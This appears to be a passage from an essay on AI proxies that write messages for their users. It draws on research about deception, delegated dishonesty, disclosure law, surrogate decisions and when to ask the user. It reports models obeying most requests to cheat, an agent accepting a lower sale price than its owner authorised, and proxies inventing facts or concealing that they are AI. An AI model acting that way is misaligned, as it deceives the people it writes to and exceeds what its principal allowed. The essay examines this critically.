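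It could also mislead him by telling only part of the truth: "I've had three invitations for this weekend already, so I'd better say no." Maya did get three invitations, but she turned them all down. He will conclude that she is going out, even though every word of the message is true.

A tactful reply would be "Thanks for asking, but I'm going to have a quiet night in." This leaves out the boat, but it gives him a correct idea of her Saturday, and he can plan around it.

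Finally, the proxy could write "I'm staying in on Saturday, but I'm free for lunch on the 20th. Maya x". This message is accurate about Maya's plans, but it hides that an AI wrote it. Maya has never seen his invitation, and he thinks she read and answered it.

Ellison, Hancock and Toma, who studied dating profiles, count as deception any "message knowingly transmitted to foster a false belief or conclusion", which covers more than lies. By this definition, the reply about three invitations is as deceptive as the one about two dinners. Some people would still think the lie is worse, because a listener has to be able to rely on what others tell him, but he draws his own conclusion from a selective truth and could have asked another question. This defence of selective truth is weaker for a proxy, because it can search years of Maya's messages for the true facts most likely to mislead him.

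The word "knowingly" is also hard to apply to a proxy. Maya knows her Saturday is empty but hasn't seen the message. The proxy wrote it, but people disagree about whether software knows anything. On a strict reading, nobody has deceived the friend, though he is as misled as if Maya had lied to him. It would be more useful to ask whether the proxy had information showing the message was false, such as her calendar, and whether someone set it up to ignore that information.

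Tact can mislead too. If the proxy always declines politely, the friend may think Maya would love to come another time, and he may keep inviting her for years. The proxy can be tactful by leaving out her reasons, but it shouldn't let him stay mistaken about something he is relying on.

### A profile as a promise

People allow each other some exaggeration. To find out how much, Ellison, Hancock and Toma (2011) interviewed 37 online daters in New York, 25 women and 12 men, for *Profile as promise*. They asked about inaccuracies in the daters' own profiles and which kinds were acceptable.

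The daters mostly accepted small exaggerations and ones that could come true. One said it didn't matter if a man who was 5'11" claimed to be six feet tall, but it did if he was 5'5". A woman in sales thought she could say she worked in marketing because she hoped to move there, but she didn't think a janitor could claim to be a chief executive. Another claimed to go to the gym two or three times a week, although she had no membership, because she planned to join when she had the money. She thought the same claim would be unforgivable from someone who never intended to go.

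Ellison and colleagues conclude that a dating profile works like a promise that the person readers eventually meet won't be fundamentally different from the profile, even if the details aren't exact. This explains why daters were stricter about height than about smoking, since people can quit smoking before a first date but can't change their height.

Suppose Maya's proxy is writing to a possible date. "I love having people round" passes this test if she has done it twice and means to do it more often. "I give a dinner party every week" could come true, but it is a big exaggeration and she has no plan to do it. "I just got back from Portugal" fails because she can't make it true before they meet. "I'm very reliable" is harder to judge. She could become reliable, but if she comes to only two dinners out of ten, she would have to change a great deal before the date.

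The test is also stricter for messages than for profiles. Ellison and colleagues expect people to judge exaggerations more harshly when less time passes between writing and reading. A stranger might read a profile months after it was written, which gives its owner time to join the gym, but the friend will read Maya's reply within the hour.

The daters were judging their own exaggerations, so they had reason to be generous. One woman who was six feet tall hated it when men of 5'10" claimed to be six feet, a difference many other women would have forgiven. Another said she was a non-smoker because she would quit if she met the right man, but any man who replied would be meeting a smoker. The daters had also just rated the accuracy of their profiles, which may have prompted them to find excuses. The idea of a profile as a promise was the researchers' interpretation, and none of the daters described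 it that way.

A promise also needs someone who knows about it and means to keep it. The woman without a gym membership at least knew what she had claimed. But if Maya's proxy tells a date that she is taking up climbing, Maya can't try to make that true unless the proxy tells her too.

### When every proxy says "reliable"

*Profile as promise* (Ellison and Hancock, 2013) connects this idea with signalling theory, which studies when people can believe a claim that others would gain by faking. An invented example shows what could happen if proxies exaggerated freely.

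A host is choosing guests from 100 people he doesn't know, and a proxy describes each of them. Fifty are reliable and come to 90% of the dinners they accept. The other fifty are like Maya and come to 20%. A guest who turns up is worth 10 to the host, and cooking for her costs 7 whether she turns up or not. His expected gain from inviting someone is

10 × P(she comes) − 7,

so he invites only people whose chance of coming is above 70%.

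| Whose proxies say "reliable" | Chance that such a guest comes | Host's expected gain per invitation | Whom he invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 reliable people | 90% | 2 | The 50 reliable people |
| Those 50 and 20 of the others | 70% | 0 | He has no reason to invite or refuse |
| All 100 | 55% | −1.5 | Nobody |

Each unreliable user has a motive to exaggerate, because while fewer than 20 of them do it, the exaggerators get invitations, which hurts the host. Once all 100 proxies say "reliable", the host learns nothing from the word. The unreliable users then get no invitations, as before, but the reliable ones lose invitations they used to get and deserved.

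The result depends on the numbers. If the host ordered pizza and each guest cost him only 5, he would expect to gain 0.5 per guest even if all 100 proxies made the claim, so he would invite everybody. His total expected gain would be 50, compared with 200 if he could pick out the reliable people. The reliable guests would lose nothing, and the host would bear the whole loss.

A claim stays believable if making it is worse for unreliable people than for reliable ones. If guests promised to pay the host 10 whenever they failed to come, the promise would cost a reliable guest 1 on average and an unreliable one 8. Friends don't ask for such payments, but the embarrassment of not showing up has a similar effect, at least for guests who know what their proxies have said.

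One reply to this worry is that people learn to discount what they read. Ellison and colleagues suggest that a dater who claims to be 5'10" may expect readers to take this as 5'9". If everyone adds an inch and readers subtract one, the false number doesn't create a false belief.

Discounting works for heights because the exaggerated numbers still differ. A man who claims 5'10" is still shorter than one who claims 6'1". But when 100 proxies all say "reliable", no discount can recover the difference between the two groups. Discounting also penalises honest people. Readers will assume that a man who really is 5'10" is an inch shorter unless he exaggerates too, and one dater in earlier research by Ellison gave this as a reason for lying about age. Readers also have to know how much to discount. New York daters had years to learn that "curvy" was a euphemism, but a friend who gets a message from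 Maya's proxy can't know whether its developer made it slightly or very flattering.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Maya might not lie to her friend herself, but she could tell her proxy to "make me sound in demand" and leave the details to it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people become more dishonest when they can give a machine vague requests like this.

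Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one to six cents for each roll, depending on the number they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number ("if I roll a 2, report a 2"), choosing a set of example reports to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

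| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participants themselves | about 95% |
| A machine, with a rule for each number | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples they chose | about 50% |
| A machine, with a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same rates. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how people like to see themselves. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write an explicit instruction to cheat, such as "if I roll a 1, report a 6".

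A proxy's settings page could easily include a slider from "just like me" to "me at my best". If a user moved it toward "me at my best", the proxy might falsely tell someone that she had two dinners on Saturday, even though she had never said so herself. Köbis and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which US regulators acted against a tool for writing reviews because it turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims.

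In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask for significantly more of it from machines than from humans. So vagueness seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a tax that went to the Red Cross, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83% of their earnings and human agents to declare 85%.

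The agents' behavior differed much more than the instructions they received. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents obeyed 42% of requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, although they could earn a bonus for obeying. GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. A human assistant might refuse to invent two dinners for Maya, who would then have to make up the excuse herself or tell the truth.

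The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked better than general reminders about fairness and integrity. A proxy might need a similarly explicit rule, such as "never say Maya has other plans unless they are in her calendar". If Maya wants to seem in demand, she has little reason to write that rule, so the developer would probably have to write it.

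The models, which also included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are old, and newer ones may behave differently. People may also be more reluctant to deceive a friend than to cheat a researcher out of a little money. But they may see a false excuse for missing dinner as kind, and feel even less guilty about delegating it.

### Deciding what to disclose

Better instructions could stop a proxy from lying, but it would still have to decide how much of the truth to tell. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system for this in *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*. Most earlier work on privacy tried to make AI systems reveal as little as possible, but Zhang and colleagues point out that people also share private things on purpose, to make friends or get help.

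Their system divides the job among four AI agents. Suppose Maya misses a Sunday visit because of a medical test, and her uncle writes to ask where she was. The first agent assesses the situation, including who is asking, what he wants and whether anyone has a social goal, such as becoming closer. The second checks any rules Maya has set, weighs the benefits of telling him against the risks, and decides how much to reveal, in how much detail and when. The third, the only one with access to her private information, checks the plan and fetches only the facts it calls for. The fourth writes the reply, perhaps "I had an appointment, but I'll see you next week." Because the fourth agent is never told that the appointment was medical, her uncle can't get it to reveal the test, even if he keeps asking.

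Fifty people evaluated the system by reading five conversations and comparing it with a single model, GPT-4o, that had all of the user's information and instructions to be discreet. In the three conversations where someone asked for information the user didn't need to give, readers thought the four-part system protected privacy better and rated its replies as more appropriate (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.35). In the other two, where sharing something could help the relationship, the appropriateness ratings were almost identical (3.90 and 3.92), though the four-part system did 18% better at matching readers' views on how far to pursue the user's goal.

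Zhang and colleagues also had an AI model judge 100 conversations. When the user had nothing to gain by sharing, it rated the single model's replies as slightly more appropriate, perhaps because models tend to rate text like their own more highly. A developer who relied on a model to judge a proxy's tact could therefore choose the worse version.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the readers were onlookers, not participants in the conversations. Nobody scored whether the replies left the other person with an accurate understanding. The uncle might have been happy with "I had an appointment", or he might have worried all week. A system that hides a fact from the agent writing the reply could also lead that agent to invent a replacement, as one clone did when it made up its owner's least favourite film.

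In an earlier survey by the same team, 70 people considered letting an AI handle 12 everyday tasks involving 20 kinds of relationship. They were least willing to let it speak for them to the people closest to them, and more willing with acquaintances and at work.

### Can people tell, and do they mind?

People who talk to a proxy might protect themselves by noticing that it is an AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can do this. They had 786 people work on a creative, analytical or ethical task in groups of three over text chat. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents, but the researchers didn't say so. Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was a human or an AI.

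Participants labeled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones, a difference too small to distinguish from guessing. People who knew more about AI did no better. The conversations contained clues that let a computer tell the teammates apart with high accuracy, but people mostly relied on the wrong ones. For example, they suspected teammates who replied quickly or sounded scripted, but these impressions had little to do with who was an AI. A developer who wanted to hide a proxy could make it wait a few minutes before answering.

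These teammates were strangers. Maya's friends would have a better chance of recognizing her proxy, like those who noticed that their friends' clones were too enthusiastic, but a possible date would have little to compare its messages with. Wrong guesses also hurt people who write their own messages. If Maya types a quick, fluent message herself, a stranger may decide that her proxy wrote it.

Many people mind when a personal message comes from AI. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a box in which the artist Olivia Tai collects anonymous confessions about AI from passers-by. One reads, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behaviour, asked people to imagine using AI for personal messages and found that those who had used AI before felt as guilty as those who hadn't. They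 felt they were being dishonest.

Admitting to using AI doesn't solve the problem. Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, told the AP that people see those who use AI as lazier, less competent and less trustworthy, even when they are open about it. He thinks people want their friends to make an effort because effort shows that they care about the relationship. This is another example of signalling. A long birthday message used to be some evidence of affection because it took twenty minutes to write, but a proxy can write one for everyone in Maya's contacts.

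Claessens's finding gives users a reason to hide their proxies, and Yan and colleagues' experiment suggests that they would often succeed with strangers. Attitudes may soften, though, and some uses already seem more acceptable, such as helping someone with dyslexia or a couple who don't share a native language. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggests using AI only if you would be comfortable telling the other person that you had. Maya might be comfortable telling her friend that software had found a time for lunch, but she might not want him to know that it had written "I've missed you".

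### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. A recent amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but not this one (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the rule to agents that manage correspondence, make bookings or negotiate. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for, no later than its first interaction with someone. For example, an email could carry an AI label at the top. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". So in the halfway case, a proxy writing as Maya's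 assistant would need to say that the assistant is an AI.

The duty falls on the company that provides the agent. Maya has no duty under the Act if she uses her proxy only in her private life. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

The rule doesn't cover messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent, so Maya can still use AI as a writing aid without telling anyone. The Commission adds that companies shouldn't avoid disclosure just because a person could review the message. A user who taps "approve" without reading arguably hasn't reviewed it, but the guidelines don't say how a company would know. They also exempt exchanges between AI systems that aren't meant to reach a person. If Maya's proxy and her friend's proxy agree on a date, they might not have to disclose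 anything until one of them reports to a human.

Employers must also label the realistic imitations of real people they use. The Commission's examples include an avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees.

Some of this could change, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Conventus Law noted in response to an earlier draft of the guidelines that the Act never uses the word "agent", so a company could argue that the Commission has gone beyond the text.

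Article 50 also deals only with who is speaking. An email labelled "Written by an AI agent for Maya" would meet the requirement even if it falsely told her friend that she had two other dinners on Saturday. But the label would at least prompt him to check with her. If he gets an unlabelled message from a proxy and replies "Is this really you?", the Commission expects the company to have designed the proxy to tell him that it is an AI.

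## What should a proxy do when these aims conflict?

Even a proxy that labels itself as an AI and tells no lies has to tell Maya's friend whether she is coming on Saturday. Her record suggests declining, her instructions suggest accepting, and on reflection she might want to accept and keep the evening free. People who act for others in medicine, politics and law have long faced similar conflicts, and each field has partial answers.

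### Deciding for a patient

When a patient is too ill to make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. A surrogate using substituted judgment tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, while one using the best-interests standard chooses what would do the patient the most good. If a man has always refused blood transfusions for religious reasons, substituted judgment means withholding one even if it would save his life.

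*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Surrogates are only moderately good at the question. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report on 16 studies in which 2,595 surrogates guessed which treatments a patient would want in imaginary emergencies. They were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had picked did no better than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't help overall. (Individual studies vary. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with 29% higher accuracy.)

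Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that ignores the individual patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. The surrogates' knowledge of the patient apparently added very little, though these scenarios were probably easier than average.

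High agreement can also hide poor knowledge of the individual, as it did with digital twins. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered treatments for a stroke and agreed 76.5% of the time. They agreed 96% of the time on one question because almost everyone wanted the same clot-dissolving drug. Kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was never above 0.18.

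Some surrogates decide according to the patient's best interests instead of predicting what the patient would want. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates. Most liked the idea of software that predicts patients' wishes, but five said they wouldn't use it because they decided by best interests.

### A model of the patient

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose such software in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Their P4 would be a language model further trained on one patient's medical records, emails and other writing. Relatives could ask it what the patient would want. It would also predict how she would want others to decide for her, for example how much say she would want her family to have.

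Nobody has fully built and tested the P4, but another team has made a prototype using somewhat different methods. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prototype's average accuracy was up to 70.6%, about the same as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. Two of the prototype's developers had earlier doubted that a P4 could overcome the technical problems soon.

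In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if a patient once wrote to her brother about life support, her family should read that message, and see when she wrote it and whether she was joking. Training a model on the message removes this context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fall back on what people in general want, but may phrase it in her style. Marchegiani prefers software that finds relevant passages, quotes them exactly with their date and source, and sorts them into evidence for and against a treatment. The family and doctors would then decide.

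This dilemma is somewhat oversimplified. A patient who never mentioned life support may still have made fifty remarks about independence, pain and her grandmother's last year, and a model might combine them better than a tired relative could. But Marchegiani is right that a family can't easily tell from the model's answer whether it rests on those remarks or on a guess. Earp and colleagues reply that no method can be checked with certainty against the wishes of a patient who can't answer, so researchers should compare methods on people who still can.

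A proxy can usually ask Maya what she wants, which makes its position easier than a surrogate's in that respect. But a doctor who hears a husband say "I think she'd refuse" knows this is the husband's opinion, whereas a friend who reads "Yes, I'd love to" from a proxy takes it as Maya's own answer. A proxy's mistakes can also affect other people more. The patient bears most of the consequences of her treatment, while a mistake about dinner affects Maya's friend as well as Maya.

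### Delegates and trustees

In 1774 Bristol elected two members of Parliament who disagreed about whether to follow voters' instructions. Henry Cruger said that voters had a right to instruct their members, but the philosopher Edmund Burke told voters that a representative who gave up his own judgment for their opinion would be betraying them. Political theorists call a representative who follows instructions a delegate and one who relies on his own judgment a trustee. Maya's proxy acts as a delegate if it accepts dinners because she told it to, and as a trustee if it declines them because she looks exhausted.

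Burke's argument depended partly on distance, since voters hundreds of miles from Parliament had to form their opinions without hearing the debate that its members heard. A proxy can also learn something before its user does. If the friend mentions that his marriage has just ended, an instruction to keep Saturdays free looks less sensible. But unlike Burke, who couldn't consult Bristol in the middle of a debate, the proxy can message Maya in seconds.

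In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that both positions are partly right. Someone who only carries out orders is more like a tool than a representative, but someone who never responds to people's wishes isn't representing them either. Pitkin's representative acts in people's interests and may go against their wishes, but not persistently and not without a good explanation. By this standard, a proxy that declined a dinner against Maya's instructions would at least have to tell her why.

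Pitkin also distinguished standing for people, for instance by resembling them, from acting for them. A parliament with the same mix of ages and jobs as the country may still pass laws that most people hate. Similarly, a proxy may sound like its user and still say things the user disagrees with.

The political comparison is limited because a proxy's decisions appear under Maya's name. Burke voted under his own, so voters could look up what he had done and choose someone else. By 1780 he had lost so much support in Bristol that he withdrew from the election. If Maya's proxy keeps declining invitations, her friends will blame her, and she may not find out until they stop inviting her.

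### Authority to speak

Agency law deals with people who make agreements on behalf of others. In American law, an agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the person he represents wants, based on what that person has said or done. He has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes he may act and the person he represents gave the outsider grounds for that belief. If a shop owner privately tells her manager not to spend more than $500, a supplier who doesn't know about the limit may still be able to hold the owner to a $600 order.

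This distinction helps explain what went wrong when Muse sold Matt Robb's keyboard. Robb let Muse handle the conversations, but that doesn't show that he wanted it to accept a lower price. The buyer, Usman, saw messages from Robb's account and had no way of knowing about any limit. The law's reason for protecting the supplier also applies to Usman, because Robb connected Muse to his own account.

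*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes digital credentials that show whom an agent acts for and restrict what it may do. A buyer's software could then check whether a seller's agent was allowed to change the price.

But apparent authority assumes that the outsider knows he is dealing with an agent, and Usman thought he was writing to Robb. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, also treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents. A program that goes beyond its instructions can't be made to pay for the damage, as a human agent might be, because it has no money and no legal liability.

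The law also gives little help when a message is about feelings. People can ratify an unauthorised agreement by accepting it afterwards, which binds them as if they had approved it from the start. Robb could ratify the lower price. If Maya's proxy writes "I've missed you" to her friend, she can approve the message afterwards, but that won't make it true that she missed him.

### From picking a point to improvising

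Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by giving a proxy less to decide. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) describes SecondVoice, which helps people raise points they are reluctant to make themselves. Members of a group sit in the same room wearing mixed-reality headsets and see a virtual character called Bob at the table. To raise a point, a member privately chooses a type of remark (question, challenge, agree or suggest) and a topic, then confirms one of three points the AI has drafted. The system rewords it to suit the conversation. Bob waits for a pause, raises his hand and says it in his own voice, without naming the person behind it.

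Sixteen students, in groups of four, tried SecondVoice and an anonymous text board. Eight said they had used SecondVoice to express something they didn't say aloud, and three said they had used the board this way, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Four of the 13 remarks SecondVoice made led to related discussion within 20 seconds. One of them, about drinking water, prompted four people to calculate how much they would need after a shipwreck.

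Even this narrow job left room for error. Users confirmed a point but didn't see the final wording before Bob spoke. In one case the system expanded a participant's point into a longer claim, which the participant marked only partly correct. The prototype had no way to retract a remark in front of the group. Another participant felt uncomfortable when people dismissed what Bob said, because the opinion was their own. However, nobody mistook Bob for the person he was speaking for, which could happen with a proxy that uses Maya's account.

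Bai, Grønbæk and colleagues (2025) give an absent person's stand-in slightly more freedom in *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent*. Before a virtual-reality meeting, the person prepares answers to agenda items. The stand-in nods along and gives those answers when someone asks. If it has no prepared answer, it says something like "I'll get back to you on that!" The person later watches a recording from the stand-in's position, and can confirm or change its answers and reply to any questions it left open.

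In the first of two studies, 30 people met in pairs to plan a weekend with an invented friend, Lee, whose stand-in had answers about the place, activity and food. They treated its answers as real input from Lee, which helped them decide. A researcher secretly triggered the responses. The studies therefore show how people react to a stand-in that stays within its limits, but they didn't test whether an AI would stay within them.

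Dittos, which look and sound like the absent person, have also attended meetings. In *Dittos*, Leong, Tang and colleagues (2024) had ten teams meet with a Ditto and with an agent that didn't resemble their colleague. The Ditto showed particular promise in creating a sense of presence and trust, although a researcher was again controlling both agents. The hallway version that Lee and colleagues tested made conversation by itself. It invented a birthday party, and it also mentioned one colleague's interest in ships, which surprised them because the intern had learned of it indirectly. So a likeness can make people trust a proxy more without making it better at judging what to say.

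### Ranking the aims

A proxy that answers Maya's messages needs more freedom than Bob, so it needs a rule for conflicts. One simple rule puts honesty with the other person first and Maya's explicit instructions second, and uses her past behaviour only to fill gaps.

Suppose Maya's old friend invites her to something on Saturday, and she is free. The proxy must be honest, so it can't send a reply meant to make him think she is busy. It then follows her instruction to accept more invitations and uses her habits to fill in the details. It writes, "Yes, I'd love to! Is eight all right? I'll bring wine."

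The friend will probably buy food for two, but Maya's calendar shows that she cancels eight dinners out of ten. Her past behaviour is therefore relevant to whether accepting is honest, even though the rule ranks honesty first and past behaviour last. One could argue that accepting an invitation states an intention, so it is honest as long as she intends to go. But the proxy would need evidence that she does, and an instruction she gave three months ago about invitations in general is weak evidence.

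The ranking also doesn't cover conflicts between instructions. Maya may have told the proxy both to accept more invitations and to make her sound in demand. Lawyers often favor the more specific or more recent rule, but Maya's instructions are both vague, and she could have written them on the same afternoon.

Under this ranking, the proxy considers what Maya would endorse on reflection only if she has said what that is. This is partly a strength, because inferred ideals are unreliable and the proxy can't overrule her with a theory about what she really wants. But it also means the proxy will accept the birthday party for thirty, which she would decline on reflection.

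### A profile for each setting

Maya could prevent that mistake by approving a separate profile for each part of her life. With old friends, the proxy might be warm, accept when she is free and never imply that she is busy. With people she hardly knows, it might politely decline large parties. These profiles would let the proxy answer both invitations sensibly without guessing at her ideals.

A model could draft the profiles, as ASPECT does for work, and Maya could correct them. Quoting the evidence, as Marchegiani suggests, would help her do this. Next to "accept when free", she could see that she told her sister in March that she had to stop cancelling on people, and open the conversation to check whether she was serious. Earp and colleagues mention a similar proposal for patients, in which the P4 would fill in an advance directive (a record of treatment wishes) for the patient to edit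 while still able to.

Advance directives also show the weakness of this approach. Most people don't write one, and those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises. Maya's profiles would have similar gaps. Her boss might invite her to a family barbecue, or a group chat might contain her sister, two old friends and a man she met last week. People also change categories, and a proxy that still treated a new friend as a stranger could keep politely turning down their invitations.

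The profiles should differ in tone, in how much they reveal and in which invitations they favour, but not in facts. If the profile for dates says Maya loves sailing and the one for old friends says she hates boats, the proxy will be lying to someone. All the profiles should use the same calendar. Approving a profile is also a less direct way to approve a message than anything in SecondVoice, where even a confirmed point changed before it reached the group.

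### Asking when it matters

A proxy could also ask Maya whenever her aims would lead to materially different messages. It would ask whether to accept or decline, but not whether to write "See you at eight" or "8 it is!" Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* suggests that confirmation prompts often operate at the wrong level, because they cover individual operations and not the outcome. For example, Maya would learn more from "Tell him you're definitely coming?" than from "Allow your proxy to send a message?"

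If the proxy asked about everything, Maya might as well answer her own messages. It should ask only when the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

(1 − q) × L > c

L is the expected loss from the best reply the proxy could send without asking, and c is the loss from asking, including the interruption and any delay. q is the fraction of questions Maya answers without thinking. The formula assumes that those answers are no better than the proxy's guess and that her other answers are right.

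To find L, the proxy has to consider what Maya might say if it asked. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that she would decline, as her behaviour suggests, a 50% chance that she would accept, as she has instructed, and a 20% chance that she would promise to come and keep the evening free, as she might on reflection. It has already ruled out the false excuse that would serve her image, because that would be dishonest. The table shows invented losses for each mistake, to Maya and her friend combined, on a scale where interrupting Maya is a loss of 1.

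| Reply the proxy sends | Loss if she would have declined | Loss if she would have accepted | Loss if she would have promised | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Accept | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Promise | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5.1 |

For example, the expected loss from accepting is 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 2, or 2.8. Accepting is the best guess, so L is 2.8. If Maya reads every question properly, q is 0 and the proxy should ask, because 2.8 is more than 1.

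For the birthday party, mistakes might matter only a tenth as much. With the same probabilities, L would be 0.28, and the proxy should send its best guess.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the friend bears 6 of the 8 points lost when the proxy wrongly accepts, because he has bought the food, and 1 of the 2 points lost when Maya would have promised. If the proxy counted only her losses, accepting would have an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. It would then accept without asking, and the friend would bear most of the risk.

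Too many questions can make asking useless, because each unnecessary question about a party could make Maya less likely to read the one about her friend. If she taps "approve" without reading a quarter of the time, the benefit of asking falls from 2.8 to 2.1, which is still worthwhile. Once she does so about 64% of the time, asking is no longer worthwhile.

Maya should also be able to type her own answer instead of choosing one of the proxy's options, because one SecondVoice participant kept refreshing the drafts and found them too similar to express what they wanted to say. While it waits for her, the proxy can use the stand-in's method and tell the friend that he will have an answer by Thursday. The delay does little harm if he doesn't shop until Friday, though he may take it as a sign that she isn't keen.

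Even if the proxy asks Maya first, the friend won't know whether she will turn up. She may sincerely choose "promise" on Tuesday and still be exhausted on Saturday, but she will have made the promise herself.

### Noticing that there is a question

This only works if the proxy recognises that it doesn't know what Maya wants. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested a simple form of this ability in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer.

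Suppose Maya ranks dinner with her old friend first, a quiet evening second, lunch with her sister third and a big party fourth. We can't tell from this ranking whether she would prefer a weekend with the dinner and the party or one with the quiet evening and the lunch, because it doesn't show how much more she likes the dinner or how much she dislikes the party.

When the ranking didn't settle a question like this, the models said they couldn't decide in at most 20% of cases, and often in none, depending on the model and the type of ranking. They usually chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle had 20. They rarely mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption. When the ranking did settle the question, they were nearly always right.

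A proxy with this habit would often break the third rule without any sign of trouble. If it were 95% sure that Maya would accept her friend's invitation, with a 3% chance that she would decline and a 2% chance that she would promise, it would estimate L at 0.28 instead of 2.8. It would accept without asking, having applied the formula correctly to the wrong probabilities.

A developer probably couldn't detect hidden doubt here by asking the model the same question several times and looking for different answers, because a model that makes the same assumption every time will look confident. Hosseini and colleagues tried two of the models on 60 unsettled comparisons, at their usual randomness setting and at a lower one, and neither ever answered that it couldn't decide.

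Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option worked better. In another task, the models had to work out from a long list of comparisons whether someone preferred one item to another. With the extra option, all four recognised nearly every case where the list didn't contain the answer. But on the hardest questions that the list did answer, Claude's accuracy fell from 100% to 33%. The same change could lead a proxy to ask Maya about things she has already made clear, which would encourage her to stop reading the questions.

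These were abstract puzzles, and newer models may be better at them. Gaps may also be harder to spot in real messages, which are less tidy than a ranked list. A developer can reduce the risk by having the proxy draft a separate reply for each aim and checking whether the drafts disagree about attendance, dates, money or promises. This would catch the conflict over Saturday's dinner, because Maya's record and her instructions lead to different replies. It could miss the choice between two weekends, since every draft might rest on the same assumption about her ranking. Fixed rules would catch some of those cases. If the proxy always had to ask before accepting anything longer than a day, it would check with Maya about the week in Portugal even if every draft was an acceptance.
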